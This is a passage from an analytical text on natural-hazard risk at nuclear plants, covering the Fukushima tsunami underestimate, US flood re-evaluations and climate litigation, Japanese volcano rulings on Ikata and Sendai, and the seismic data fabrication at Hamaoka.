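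At a 2006 study session, TEPCO and NISA recognised that a 14 m tsunami could flood the turbine buildings and disable power equipment, according to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012). In December 2010, a government safety organisation calculated that a tsunami of about 7 m would almost certainly damage the core of a plant without a seawall, as would one of about 15 m at a plant with a seawall, according to Eco-Business' *Japan govt body detailed tsunami risks before March 11*.

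### Why the calculated height was too low

The 2002 method divided the seabed off eastern Japan into eight segments. The analyst took the largest historical earthquake in each, varied the fault's position and angle, and kept the highest resulting tsunami. Before 2011, the largest known earthquake off Fukushima was a magnitude 7.9 in 1938, and the 2011 earthquake released about 45 times as much energy.

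The same method gave 13.6 m at Onagawa, further north on the coast, because the segments there had produced larger earthquakes. The Onagawa plant stood at 14.8 m and stayed mostly dry in 2011, though the ground sank by a metre. Its owner chose that height in 1968, when the company's best estimate of the tsunami height was only about 3 m, because it also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611.

The logic tree kept the earlier cap on magnitude, with tsunami earthquakes of up to magnitude 8.5 along the trench and earthquakes of up to 8.1 in the segment nearer land off Fukushima. No branch included a joint rupture of the segments off Miyagi and Fukushima, so a magnitude 9 earthquake had zero weight however the experts answered. The society also rounded the weights to steps of 0.05 with the D'Hondt rule, which some countries use to allocate parliamentary seats. With five options, this rule gives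 zero weight to any option with less than about 4% of the support, however much that option would have added to the mean.

In *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017) measured the effect of the cap. They used two models to calculate the hazard as it stood on 10 March 2011 at a point off Fukushima where the sea is 150 m deep. Their old model kept to the magnitudes in the government's forecasts, while their new one let up to 22 segments break in many combinations, with magnitudes up to 9.6.

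| Frequency, per year | Height with old model | Height with new model |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2 m | 4 m |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3 m | 16 m |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 m | 25 m |

The 2011 tsunami was 6.9 m high at this point. Sugino and colleagues put the frequency of a tsunami that high below 10⁻⁶ a year with their old model and at about 10⁻³ with their new one. The values in the table suggest a frequency nearer 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the new model, which is still hundreds of times higher than the old estimate. They designed the new model after the disaster, so its success with the 2011 tsunami is not an independent test. The old model already allowed tsunami earthquakes anywhere along the trench, so even people who fully accepted the 2002 forecast would have thought a tsunami of this size extremely unlikely, although they would have seen that the plant was in danger from smaller ones.

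TEPCO also added no safety margin to the calculated height of 5.7 m. The civil engineers' method was already somewhat cautious, because varying the fault made the design tsunami about twice as high on average as the traces of past tsunamis. This protected against errors in modelling a known earthquake, but not against a much larger one. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that engineers commonly use a safety factor of 1.5 for earthquake shaking. Applied to the tsunami height, that factor gives 8.6 m, which would have flooded the pumps but not the reactor buildings. A factor of 2 gives 11.4 m, which is above the ground at Units 1 to 4.

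In 1997, the trade ministry asked utilities to consider a tsunami twice as high as their estimates. TEPCO replied in 2000 that doubling would raise its estimate from 5 m to 10 m and that the pumps would stop at 6 m, according to the Association for the Study of Failure.

A further weakness was that TEPCO's 2010 study used the water level near the shore as the flood level on land, as if the sea rose evenly. A long wave can run up a vertical wall to more than twice its original height. The IAEA's 2011 expert mission also noted that TEPCO seemed not to have modelled the plant's layout in its run-up calculations.

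### Science, method or organisation

The investigators agree that TEPCO and NISA underestimated the tsunami, but they explain the failure differently. The parliamentary commission, which held 900 hours of hearings, blamed the organisations, finding that Japan had entrusted nuclear regulation to the same bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power, and that officials had put their organisations' interests ahead of public safety. The government's investigation committee also criticised operators for delays in emergency cooling. Acton and Hibbs think this criticism is unfair because the operators had lost their instruments and were working in the dark.

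In its own report, TEPCO put more of the blame on the science. It argued that the 2011 earthquake matched neither the forecast nor Satake's model, and ruptured a much larger area than either. It also called its earlier assessments conservative. In October 2012, however, Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) reported that TEPCO had changed its position.

Acton and Hibbs attribute the failure to both method and regulation. They argue that TEPCO and NISA paid too little attention to old tsunamis, failed to follow up the 2008 simulations, and lagged behind international practice. European plants had strengthened their defences against extreme events after the Blayais flood, and Japanese operators knew about it. Acton and Hibbs say only that better practice "might" have predicted the disaster, because warnings are easier to recognise afterwards.

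The tsunami specialists Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that competent reviewers would have noticed the errors. They also argue that the largest earthquake known on a plate boundary should be assumed possible anywhere along it. By that rule, TEPCO should have designed for an earthquake of at least magnitude 8.2. They also blame the regulator for accepting different design earthquakes at neighbouring plants.

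Their rule would have been a large improvement, but it would still have fallen short of magnitude 9. They also overstate how obvious it was to specialists at the time, since a US NRC report had ranked Japan's tsunami methods among the most advanced in the world.

### The case that nobody could have prevented it

Several scientists told Japanese courts that accepted theory ruled out an earthquake like that of 2011. They cited signs that the plates off Fukushima were only weakly locked, and a supposed link between giant earthquakes and young seafloor, though the 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already cast doubt on that link. They also said that no research paper before 2011 had made a specific scientific case for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The head of the committee that issued the 2002 forecast called the forecast's reasoning crude, but said the committee had no grounds to rule such an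 earthquake out.

A tsunami engineer argued that an existing plant needs new walls or watertight buildings only against tsunamis that have already happened or that scientists agree are likely. That rule could guide spending, but it assigns a frequency of zero to every event that is both disputed and unrecorded. In a logic tree, giving the forecast of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima a weight of only 10% still implies one about every 5,300 years.

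The other defence is that protection based on the 2008 calculation would have failed. That calculation put the highest water at the southern end of the site. TEPCO might therefore have built its highest walls there, but the real tsunami also came over the eastern side. A panel of the US National Academies doubted that raising the generators and electrical equipment would have been enough.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu reply that generators placed 6 m above the ground would probably have survived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. But generators alone would not have been enough, because the tsunami also destroyed the seawater pumps, which most of the generators needed for cooling, and flooded the panels that distributed power. Acton and Hibbs therefore list several measures together: generators and batteries on high ground or in watertight bunkers, watertight connections to the safety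 systems, and protected pumps or another way to remove heat. These measures do not depend on predicting the direction of the wave.

### What the courts decided

Japanese law requires TEPCO to compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, so whether the tsunami was foreseeable mattered most in cases against the state and TEPCO's executives.

Three of the first four high court rulings on the state's responsibility found it liable. On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered protection based on the 2008 calculation, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall, but the larger tsunami of 2011 would still have flooded the plant. The majority did not decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, thought that the government could also have required watertight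 buildings and that these could have prevented the accident.

The cases against the executives depended on the forecast's reliability. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The court considered the forecast reliable enough to require action and thought that watertight buildings could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

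Three months earlier, on 5 March 2025, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of two former vice-presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, on charges of professional negligence. The third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in 2024. Prosecutors had to show that the executives should have foreseen a tsunami above 10 m clearly enough to justify shutting the plant down, and the courts found the forecast too uncertain for that.

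These decisions do not show that the hazard was low, because a forecast can be too doubtful to support a conviction and still imply a tsunami frequency far above what is acceptable for a nuclear plant.

### How Japan estimates the hazard now

The society published its probabilistic method in September 2011, warning in the preface that the report did not yet include earthquakes like the one that March. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA in 2012, issued new tsunami rules in 2013. Under these rules, operators choose a design tsunami from a set of severe scenarios, then use a hazard curve to check how often a tsunami would exceed it. JNES's *Tsunami hazard* (2013) reports that research on probabilistic methods contributed to the guidelines for reviewing design heights.

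Sugino and colleagues, two of whom work for the regulator, show how analysts can now build the scenarios. They calculate the magnitude from the area of plate boundary that could break, which may include several segments at once, instead of taking it from the historical record. For magnitudes of 8.9 and above, they assume that 15% of the fault slips three times as far as the average. They try different positions for the high-slip patches because nobody can predict where the largest slip will be, and they allow for segments that break one after another.

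The frequency of large earthquakes with no known history can be estimated by extending the Gutenberg–Richter law from smaller ones. For Fukushima, counting earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 7 between 1980 and February 2011 and extrapolating to magnitude 9 gave a frequency that roughly matched the government's later estimate for earthquakes like that of 2011.

The analyst still has to decide how much of the boundary can break at once. In this example, a magnitude 9.6 earthquake along both the Japan Trench and the trench to its north contributes most to the hazard at frequencies of one in 10,000 a year and below. Such an earthquake would be larger than any recorded.

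## Recalculating flood hazards at US plants after Fukushima

On 12 March 2012, a year after the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, the NRC told the owners of all US power reactors to recalculate the floods that could reach their plants. At nearly nine in ten of the sites that went through the process, at least one kind of flood exceeded the design basis. The results helped the NRC judge whether plants had enough protection. They were much less useful for PSAs, because the standard method gives a worst-case water level without a frequency.

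### What the NRC asked for

Flood protection varied among US plants because they were designed at different times. According to the NRC's *Request for Information* (2012), some design bases did not account for rain falling on the site itself. Some plants relied on workers to put up sandbags and temporary walls in time. The NRC also worried about a "cliff-edge" effect, in which slightly deeper water disables many more systems, for example by rising above a doorsill.

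Owners had to consider local rain, rivers, dam failures, storm surges and seiches, tsunamis, shifting river channels, and combinations of these. For each, the analyst started with simple, pessimistic assumptions. If the calculated water level was no higher than the design level, the analyst could stop. Otherwise, the analyst refined the calculation with better data until the level fell below the design level or no further refinement was possible.

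Suppose a plant can withstand 10 feet of water. The first estimate of the flood's height is 12 feet, better rainfall data reduce it to 10.8, and a better model of the drains reduces it to 9.7. The analyst stops there. If every step was still pessimistic, 9.7 feet is a safe upper estimate. But analysts keep checking an estimate only while it is above the plant's limit, so they are less likely to find a mistake that makes it too low.

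If the recalculated flood exceeded a plant's design basis, the owner had to propose interim measures when submitting the results, which were due within one to three years. The owner then had up to two more years to assess how the whole plant would cope throughout the flood. In a second phase, NRC staff would decide whether to require changes. The recalculated flood did not automatically become the new design basis.

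### What the plants found

The NRC's *Treatment of Reevaluated Flood Hazard Information* (2019) describes the status of 58 sites in August 2019, when some assessments were still pending.

| Result | Sites |
|---|---|
| All floods within the design basis | 6 |
| At least one flood beyond it, shorter "focused evaluation" | 43 |
| At least one flood beyond it, full "integrated assessment" | 6 |
| Deferred because the owner planned to close the plant | 3 |

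Excluding the deferred sites, the recalculated flood hazard exceeded the design basis at 49 of 55 sites. The calculations were pessimistic and an exceedance could be small, so this does not mean that those 49 sites were likely to flood.

Local rain was a problem at all four plants whose remedies the NRC describes. Turkey Point in Florida also had to improve its protection against storm surge, and Comanche Peak in Texas had to prepare for a larger river flood. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, heavy rain threatened the exhaust stacks of an emergency diesel generator. The owner planned to use FLEX, the industry's system of portable pumps, generators and other backup equipment, but also promised to protect the stacks. It finished that work in November 2017, and the plant no longer needed FLEX for this flood. The repair was minor, but a storm that floods the generator can also bring down power lines,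 leaving the plant dependent on that generator.

In February 2019 NRC staff wanted more information about 21 sites. By August they had decided that none of these needed further regulatory action, after the owners showed that they had made the necessary changes or formally committed to them. That brought the number of sites needing no further action to 47, with eight still under review.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) that the NRC found no need to require modifications at any plant. This was partly because the NRC gave owners credit for changes they had made or promised voluntarily. Such a promise is weaker than a legal requirement, though NRC procedures allow staff to consider making it one.

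### A maximum with no frequency

Engineers traditionally calculate a river's probable maximum flood, the largest flood they consider reasonably possible. They estimate the heaviest rain that could fall on the river's basin, assume conditions that send much of it into the river, and calculate how high the water would rise at the plant.

The probable maximum flood has no stated probability, so a PSA, which needs a frequency for every level of flooding, cannot use it directly. If the flood were certain to damage the core, the accident frequency would equal the flood's frequency, which could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million a year. NRC officials gave GAO the same range for many of the natural hazards they consider in licensing.

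Estimating the probable maximum flood also requires judgment. The NRC found sites where neighbouring reactors had different estimates because engineers had used different methods when each was licensed. A river can have only one true maximum at a given place, so at least one of the estimates was wrong.

Analysts can try to estimate the frequency of a probable maximum flood by extending a flood-frequency curve, but the result depends heavily on how they extend it. Suppose a plant on the Tennessee River has a probable maximum flood of 1.2 million cubic feet per second. A study of 4,000 years of the river's floods gave central estimates of 540,000 for the 1,000-year flood and 700,000 for the 10,000-year flood, an increase of 30%. If each further tenfold increase in return period adds another 30%, the probable maximum flood has a return period of about 1.1 million years. The upper confidence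 limits, 620,000 and 900,000, rise by 45%, and extending them the same way gives about 60,000 years. Neither figure is reassuring, because the sediments show that a flood of about 1.1 million cubic feet per second probably occurred in the 1600s.

### Dams upstream of Oconee

A dam failure can cause a flood that has little to do with rainfall. The Oconee plant in South Carolina is downstream of two earth and rock dams, including Jocassee Dam, and about two million acre-feet of water (2.5 cubic kilometres). Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, gives these figures in nuclear-news' *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing* (2026).

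An analyst can estimate how often such a dam fails by counting failures at similar dams, but has to decide which dams are similar. Suppose that large earth and rock dams have had five failures in 25,000 dam-years. The Jeffreys mean is 5.5/25,000, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The plant's owner might object that its dam is better built than most, and count only modern dams that have been full for several years. If these have had no failures in 8,000 dam-years, the mean falls to 0.5/8,000, or 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

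The owner may be right, but the smaller record does not prove it. Even if modern dams failed as often as the rest, at five failures per 25,000 dam-years, there would be a 20% chance of seeing none in 8,000 dam-years. If the flood would disable every safety system, the choice of which dams to count changes the calculated frequency of core damage by a factor of 3.5. Inspecting the actual dam could help, but turning the findings into a frequency requires expert judgment.

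The NRC proposed a formal study of dam failures in 2010, approved it in February 2012, and planned to use data from the flood recalculations in it. In September 2012, an NRC engineer, Richard Perkins, accused the agency of blacking out parts of a report on dam failures to avoid embarrassment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Perkins told the NRC's inspector general that the agency had long held relevant safety information and failed to act on it. Outsiders cannot check an estimate of how often dams fail without seeing the analysis behind it, though the accusation is not itself evidence for any particular failure frequency.

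### Calculating a flood hazard curve

A probabilistic flood hazard assessment produces a hazard curve instead of a single worst case. For a river, the analyst simulates many thousands of years of weather, randomly choosing each storm's rainfall and position, the soil moisture, and the reservoir levels. The analyst then uses a model to calculate the water level each storm would cause at the plant. If the water rises above the plant's platform in 20 of 100,000 simulated years, the estimated frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Simulating more years reduces the random error in this estimate, but not the error from the rainfall statistics, which come from a much shorter record.

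For hurricane surge, analysts use the joint probability method, which has the same structure as the earthquake hazard integral:

λ(S > h) = ν ∫ P(S > h | x) f(x) dx

Here ν is the number of hurricanes a year that pass near the site, and x stands for a hurricane's features, such as its central pressure, size, speed, direction and landfall point. The joint probability density of these features is f(x), and P(S > h | x) is the chance that a hurricane with features x produces a surge S higher than h.

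Suppose a hurricane passes near a plant once every ten years. One in ten of these hurricanes is intense, and one in 20 takes the worst track for the site. In the table, intensity and track are assumed to be independent, and the chances of a surge above 4 m are invented.

| Hurricane | Frequency, per year | Chance of surge above 4 m | Exceedances per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense, worst track | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 60% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
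| Intense, other track | 9.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Moderate, worst track | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 2% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Moderate, other track | 8.6 × 10⁻² | 0 | 0 |

The total is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or about once in 2,500 years. A local tide gauge may never have recorded a 4 m surge, but the analyst can estimate how often one would occur because intense hurricanes and bad tracks are each fairly common. The weak point is the assumption that the two are independent. If intense hurricanes took the worst track twice as often as other hurricanes, the first row's contribution to the total would double.

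Experts can disagree about the rainfall statistics, the hurricane probabilities and the models that turn them into water levels. The Structured Hazard Assessment Committee Process for Flooding (SHAC-F) adapts the SSHAC process to these questions.

The NRC held a workshop on probabilistic flood assessment in 2013, covering extreme rain, rivers, dams, storm surge, tsunamis and combined events, and has held others nearly every year since. But its 2012 request told plant owners to use the guidance it already applied to new reactors, so most plants finished their recalculations without a full hazard curve.

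### The 2019 decision

After Fukushima, the NRC ordered plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool in an event beyond the design basis, which is the purpose of FLEX. Its staff then drafted a rule that would have required these arrangements to work in the recalculated floods at every site. On 24 January 2019 the commissioners removed that requirement. They decided that it was not necessary for adequate protection of the public, and told staff to consider each plant separately under the rules for imposing new requirements on existing plants.

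The vote was three to two. The dissenting commissioners, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, wanted plants to prepare for the hazards that modern methods had revealed. The strongest argument for their position is that backup equipment is meant for floods that disable the main equipment. If the backup equipment is stored in a building that can withstand only the original design flood, a larger flood could destroy the main and backup equipment together.

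An argument for the majority's approach is that a recalculated flood with no estimated frequency might happen once in 10,000 years at one site and once in 10 million years at another, and a uniform rule would require the same response to both. The practical effect was smaller than the dispute suggests, because most of the owners whose assessments the NRC had finished reviewing had shown that their backup arrangements would work in the recalculated flood, or had made or promised the necessary changes.

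### When the past is a poor guide

GAO criticised the NRC in 2024 for relying on historical data and making little use of climate projections. The NRC had not required climate projections in the post-Fukushima flood studies. The agency does not reassess natural hazards when it renews a plant's licence, and by January 2024 it had renewed licences at 49 of the 54 operating plants.

Climate change undermines the assumption of a constant frequency. GAO lists projected sea-level rises by 2050 ranging from 0.5 feet in the Northwest to 1.9 feet on the western Gulf coast. The effect on flood frequency depends on the surge curve. The table uses the two invented curves from the discussion of French surges and assumes that the sea rises but the surges do not change.

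| Sea-level rise | Return period of the old 10,000-year level, curve A | Return period, curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 feet (0.15 m) | 4,700 years | 7,400 years |
| 1.9 feet (0.58 m) | 550 years | 2,900 years |

The larger rise makes flooding above the old level 18 times as frequent on curve A and 3.4 times as frequent on curve B. Sea-level rise matters more on curve A because its extreme surges are closer together in height. Stronger hurricanes would make flooding even more frequent on either curve.

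NRC officials told GAO that safety margins and multiple layers of defence already allow for climate change. That could be right, but GAO found that the NRC had not done an assessment to demonstrate it. The officials also argued that climate projections would make PSA results more uncertain. This argument is weaker, because leaving a real uncertainty out of a calculation only makes the result look more precise. Finally, they said that no historical trend had shown a need for adjustment, but the record at a single site is too short to reveal a trend in very rare floods.

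GAO recommended that the NRC assess whether its processes cover climate risk, fix any gaps, and write guidance on using climate projections. The NRC replied in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Response to GAO-24-106326* (2024) that it was reviewing the latest National Climate Assessment and its own guides, and would address any gaps significant for safety. Since 2022 it had also been studying how to add sea-level rise to storm surge estimates. All three recommendations were still open in June 2026.

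Some plant owners already use climate projections. EPRI's *Story Map* describes assessments of how future heat, drought and storms could affect equipment and reliable operation. For new plants, current NRC rules require historical data but do not forbid projections. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the agency proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing in mid-2026. The NRC could adopt projections without waiting for a new rule.

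### The appeals court and the hundredfold margin

Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club challenged the general environmental study that the NRC uses for licence renewals, arguing that it neglected how ageing equipment and climate change affect accident risk. At the October 2025 hearing, Judge Patricia Millett asked how a risk assessment could be reasonable if it covered past risk instead of "the risk to come", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025).

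On 21 July 2026, Millett and two other judges unanimously ruled for the NRC. The court's opinion in *Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, by Garcia (2026), relies heavily on the NRC's finding that its newer probability-weighted estimates of severe-accident impacts were on average about 120 times lower than the upper estimates it had used in 1996. The NRC had already called the impacts "small" at the 1996 level. The challengers offered no estimate showing that climate change could eliminate much of this margin.

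A simple calculation supports the court on this point. If floods cause 5% of a plant's accident risk and become 18 times as frequent, the total risk rises by 85%. Floods would have to become about 2,000 times as frequent to raise the total a hundredfold.

The calculation depends on the 5% being accurate. The NRC concentrated on earthquakes and fires because they usually contribute most to the risk from external events, but it acknowledged that floods are "generally, but not always" less important. An average over many plants is a poor guide to the risk at one plant whose flood risk is badly underestimated, as Fukushima Daiichi's was.

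Diane Curran, the challengers' lawyer, objected that the NRC had never evaluated how climate change affects accident risk and so could not know that the margin was large enough. The court did not require the NRC to do that evaluation. Under US environmental law, the judges had to decide whether the NRC had explained its choices reasonably, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told courts to give agencies wide latitude in such cases.

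The ruling still allows challenges at individual plants. Opponents can ask the NRC to waive the general finding if they show special circumstances, and owners must disclose significant new information when they apply for renewal. Beyond Nuclear says it will continue to contest renewals at Oconee, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and North Anna in Virginia.

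## How Japanese courts and regulators have judged unobserved hazards

The Hiroshima High Court has twice ordered a reactor to stay shut because of a distant volcano, and has twice lifted the order. Its judges disagreed about caldera eruptions, which nobody in Japan has witnessed in recorded history. In such an eruption, a huge body of magma empties rapidly and the ground above it sinks, leaving a basin called a caldera. Much of the magma comes out as pyroclastic flows, mixtures of hot gas, ash and rock that rush along the ground.

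### The volcano guide

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reviews plants against its volcano guide, which it issued in 2013 and last reworded substantially in 2019. No reactor design can withstand pyroclastic flows, which, according to the guide, often exceed 500°C and have sometimes crossed wide stretches of water.

A plant's owner starts by listing every volcano within 160 km that has erupted in the past 2.58 million years. The radius is based on the greatest distance that pyroclastic flows from such volcanoes have travelled in Japan. The owner can drop a volcano whose activity has clearly died away, for example one that has been quiet for longer than its longest previous gap between eruptions. A volcano that has erupted in the past 11,700 years always stays on the list.

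For each remaining volcano, the owner has to show that the chance of an eruption is "sufficiently small" while there is nuclear fuel at the plant. Failing that, the owner has to show that flows, lava or landslides are sufficiently unlikely to reach the plant. If the owner can show neither, the site is unsuitable. The guide doesn't give a numerical threshold for "sufficiently small".

Owners must also monitor any volcano whose flows may have reached the site in the past 2.58 million years. They watch for earthquakes, ground movement and changes in gas. They must also have a plan to shut down the reactor and remove the fuel if the readings change significantly.

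Volcanic ash travels further than the flows, but a plant can withstand it if its roofs bear the weight and its emergency generators keep running. A team set up by the regulator found the measurements and models too uncertain to set a design level for ash the way one is set for earthquakes. Plant owners instead make cautious assumptions. For example, they assume all the ash falls within 24 hours unless they can justify another duration.

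### From a national rate to one volcano

Suppose, in round numbers, that geologists have dated ten giant eruptions across Japan in the past 120,000 years. The Jeffreys mean is then 10.5/120,000 = 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about once in 11,400 years. The 95th percentile is less than three times the 5th, so the national rate is fairly well known if the geological record is complete.

That rate does not give the rate for any one volcano. The table divides it among ten volcanoes in different ways.

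| Assumption | Frequency for one volcano, per year |
|---|---|
| All ten are equally active | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One causes half of the eruptions | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ for that one, 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ for each of the others |
| The volcano no longer has enough magma | 0 |

The estimate for a plant also has to include the combined rates for all the volcanoes that could affect it. The Sendai plant, which is in Kyushu and far from the north-eastern city of Sendai, has at least five calderas within 160 km.

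The alternative is to use a single volcano's record. Mount Aso, also in Kyushu, had a giant eruption about 90,000 years ago. With none since, the Jeffreys mean is 0.5/90,000, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, with a 90% range from 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate leaves out any earlier giant eruptions of Aso, which would raise it. It also assumes a constant rate, although a volcano may need a long time to refill with magma.

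This estimate gives an 82% probability that the true frequency is below one in 100,000 a year, but only a 33% probability that it is below one in a million. Whether the risk is "sufficiently small" therefore depends on the threshold, which the guide does not specify, and on who has the burden of proof.

### Whether anyone could see one coming

Monitoring helps only if a giant eruption gives recognisable signs years ahead, because fuel fresh from a reactor has to cool in water for years before anyone can move it off the site. In the guide, the regulator acknowledges that scientists do not fully understand how a giant eruption develops. Nobody has measured the build-up to one in Japan, so it is unknown what the signs would look like or how often they would be false alarms.

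Monitoring reduces the rate of eruptions without a usable warning from λ to λ × (1 − d), where d is the chance of such a warning. Even if d were 50%, the rate would only halve, and no record exists from which to estimate d.

The regulator says its review does not depend on predicting eruptions. In its October 2019 proposal to revise the guide, its staff explained that owners assess a volcano's present state from current knowledge and do not need to forecast when or how strongly it will erupt. The regulator had given a similar answer about ash in its 2017 replies to public comments, where it asked owners only to set a cautious trigger for starting preparations. That works for ash because workers can fit filters quickly, but it is less convincing for a giant eruption, where a judgment that a volcano is quiet today has to hold for decades.

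### The rulings on Sendai and Ikata

Japanese courts take their rule on the burden of proof from a 1992 Supreme Court judgment about the Ikata plant, quoted in *原発再稼働に関する訴訟* (Muranaka, 2017), a law article on restart cases. The burden would normally fall on the residents who sue, but because the government holds all the safety documents, it must first show that its approval was not unreasonable. If it fails, the court presumes that the approval was unreasonable. Muranaka notes that this rule has also influenced civil suits since the Fukushima accident.

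In the Sendai case, the district court refused to stop the reactors. According to Kyushu Electric's summary of the ruling, the court found that volcanology gave the company's assessment some support. On 6 April 2016 the Miyazaki branch of the Fukuoka High Court dismissed the residents' appeal on a broader ground. It held that a court can judge a plant's safety only by how much danger society accepts, and that Japan's nuclear law reflects this. The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom, which opposes nuclear power, protested that the standard was too vague and that the judges had abandoned their responsibility.

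The Hiroshima High Court took the opposite course on 13 December 2017, barring Shikoku Electric from running Ikata 3, about 130 km from Aso, until 30 September 2018. According to Shikoku Electric's *Report from Shikoku EPCO* (2018), the judges accepted the rules and the regulator's findings on earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents. On volcanoes, they held that current science could not show that volcanic activity at Aso was sufficiently unlikely during the plant's life. They found the regulator's approval unreasonable on this point and therefore presumed a concrete danger to the residents.

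The court considered the eruption of 90,000 years ago instead of the frequency of major eruptions, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Uncertain future for nuclear policy after high court ruling*. This was consistent with the original wording of the 2013 guide, which required an owner who could not rule out an eruption or estimate its size to assume the volcano's largest past eruption. For Aso, that meant flows that might reach Ikata. The judges also found that Shikoku had underestimated the ash's thickness, according to Kawai's *準備書面（30）* (2018), a brief for the city of Hakodate in its suit against another plant.

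### How the regulator changed the test

Less than three months after the order, the regulator's staff issued a new interpretation in a note dated 7 March 2018. An owner could treat a giant eruption as sufficiently unlikely if the volcano was not close to having one and there was no concrete scientific reason to expect one during the plant's life. To estimate the size of other eruptions, the owner could use the largest eruption since the last giant one. An owner who met the first test could therefore exclude the eruption of 90,000 years ago and would no longer have to assume the flows that had decided the Ikata case.

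The new wording also makes ignorance about a volcano count in the owner's favour, because there is rarely a concrete reason to expect an eruption from a poorly understood volcano. Under the old wording, the same ignorance counted against the owner, who could not show that the risk was small.

The staff conceded that a giant eruption was not impossible, but argued that society accepts the risk because no laws or disaster plans outside nuclear regulation prepare for one. The argument is partly right. Such an eruption would devastate a region with or without a reactor, and radiation would add little harm where pyroclastic flows had already killed everyone. But it could add a great deal of harm farther away, where people would otherwise survive and return. The lack of other rules is also weak evidence that society accepts the risk, since a government can refuse to approve a reactor near a volcano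 even though it cannot move a city out of the volcano's reach.

The regulator added the new test to the guide on 18 December 2019 and described the revision as a clarification. Under the 2013 guide, adequate monitoring was a condition for accepting a site near such a volcano. The revision made monitoring a separate check that the original assessment still holds.

### The later judgments

The Hiroshima High Court cancelled its own order on 25 September 2018, calling fears that an eruption could damage the plant "groundless" (The Japan Times, 2018). A month later, the district court refused to extend the ban because it considered a major eruption of Aso very unlikely.

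Residents of Yamaguchi Prefecture then won a second injunction on 17 January 2020, a month after the regulator revised the guide, to last until the first judgment in their main lawsuit. According to the Hiroshima High Court's 2021 decision, the judges had found that the regulator was wrong to accept that there was no active fault along the nearby coast, which spared Shikoku from calculating the shaking from a very close earthquake. They had also rejected the regulator's conclusion on volcanic danger. According to World Nuclear News' *Second injunction keeps Ikata reactor offline*, the presiding judge thought that Shikoku had underestimated the impact of an Aso eruption. Shikoku replied that it had used the latest science and called the decision "totally unacceptable". The High Court cancelled this injunction too in 2021.

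Residents have since lost several full lawsuits. Courts dismissed a suit by people in Oita Prefecture and another by people living mostly 40 to 140 km from Ikata. Appeal courts upheld the permits for Sendai 1 and 2 and Genkai 3 and 4. The hazard from Aso was no lower when the injunctions were reversed than when they were granted. A giant eruption there has a frequency of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is too high for a probabilistic safety assessment to leave out if pyroclastic flows are likely to reach the plant.

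### Choosing the earthquake at Hamaoka

The main question in the volcano cases was how to treat missing evidence. In the Hamaoka case, the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, manipulated the evidence it gave the regulator. The plant is on the coast about 200 km west of Tokyo, above the expected source of a giant earthquake in the Nankai Trough. Chubu Electric shut it in 2011 at the government's request and later applied to restart Units 3 and 4.

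The company had to estimate the strongest shaking that the plant should withstand. For part of this work, it simulated the rupture of a fault many times with random variations. It told the regulator that it made 20 simulated ground motions for each case, averaged their strength at different vibration periods, and used the motion closest to the average. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, describes what Chubu later admitted doing instead:

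- In Method 1, in use since about 2012, staff generated sets of 20 again and again until one gave a result close to what they wanted.
- In Method 2, in use from about 2018, they picked the motion they wanted first and then assembled 19 others that made it look average.

An invented example shows how much each method can hide. Suppose the simulated motions have a median of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the natural logarithm. Averaging 20 of them divides the scatter by √20, so an honestly calculated average is usually within about 7% of 1,000 gal.

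| Procedure | Typical result, gal |
|---|---|
| One random set of 20 | 1,000 |
| Method 1, lowest of 20 sets | 880 |
| Method 1, lowest of 100 sets | 850 |
| Method 2, a motion two standard deviations below the median | 550 |

Method 1 has limited effect on a single measure of strength, because even the luckiest average stays near the true one. Method 2 can hide almost any reduction within the scatter. On hazard curves as steep as those in most nuclear studies, shaking at a site would exceed 550 gal about 2.5 to 8 times as often as 1,000 gal. Even when followed honestly, the procedure is not especially cautious, since about half of the simulated motions are stronger than the one it selects.

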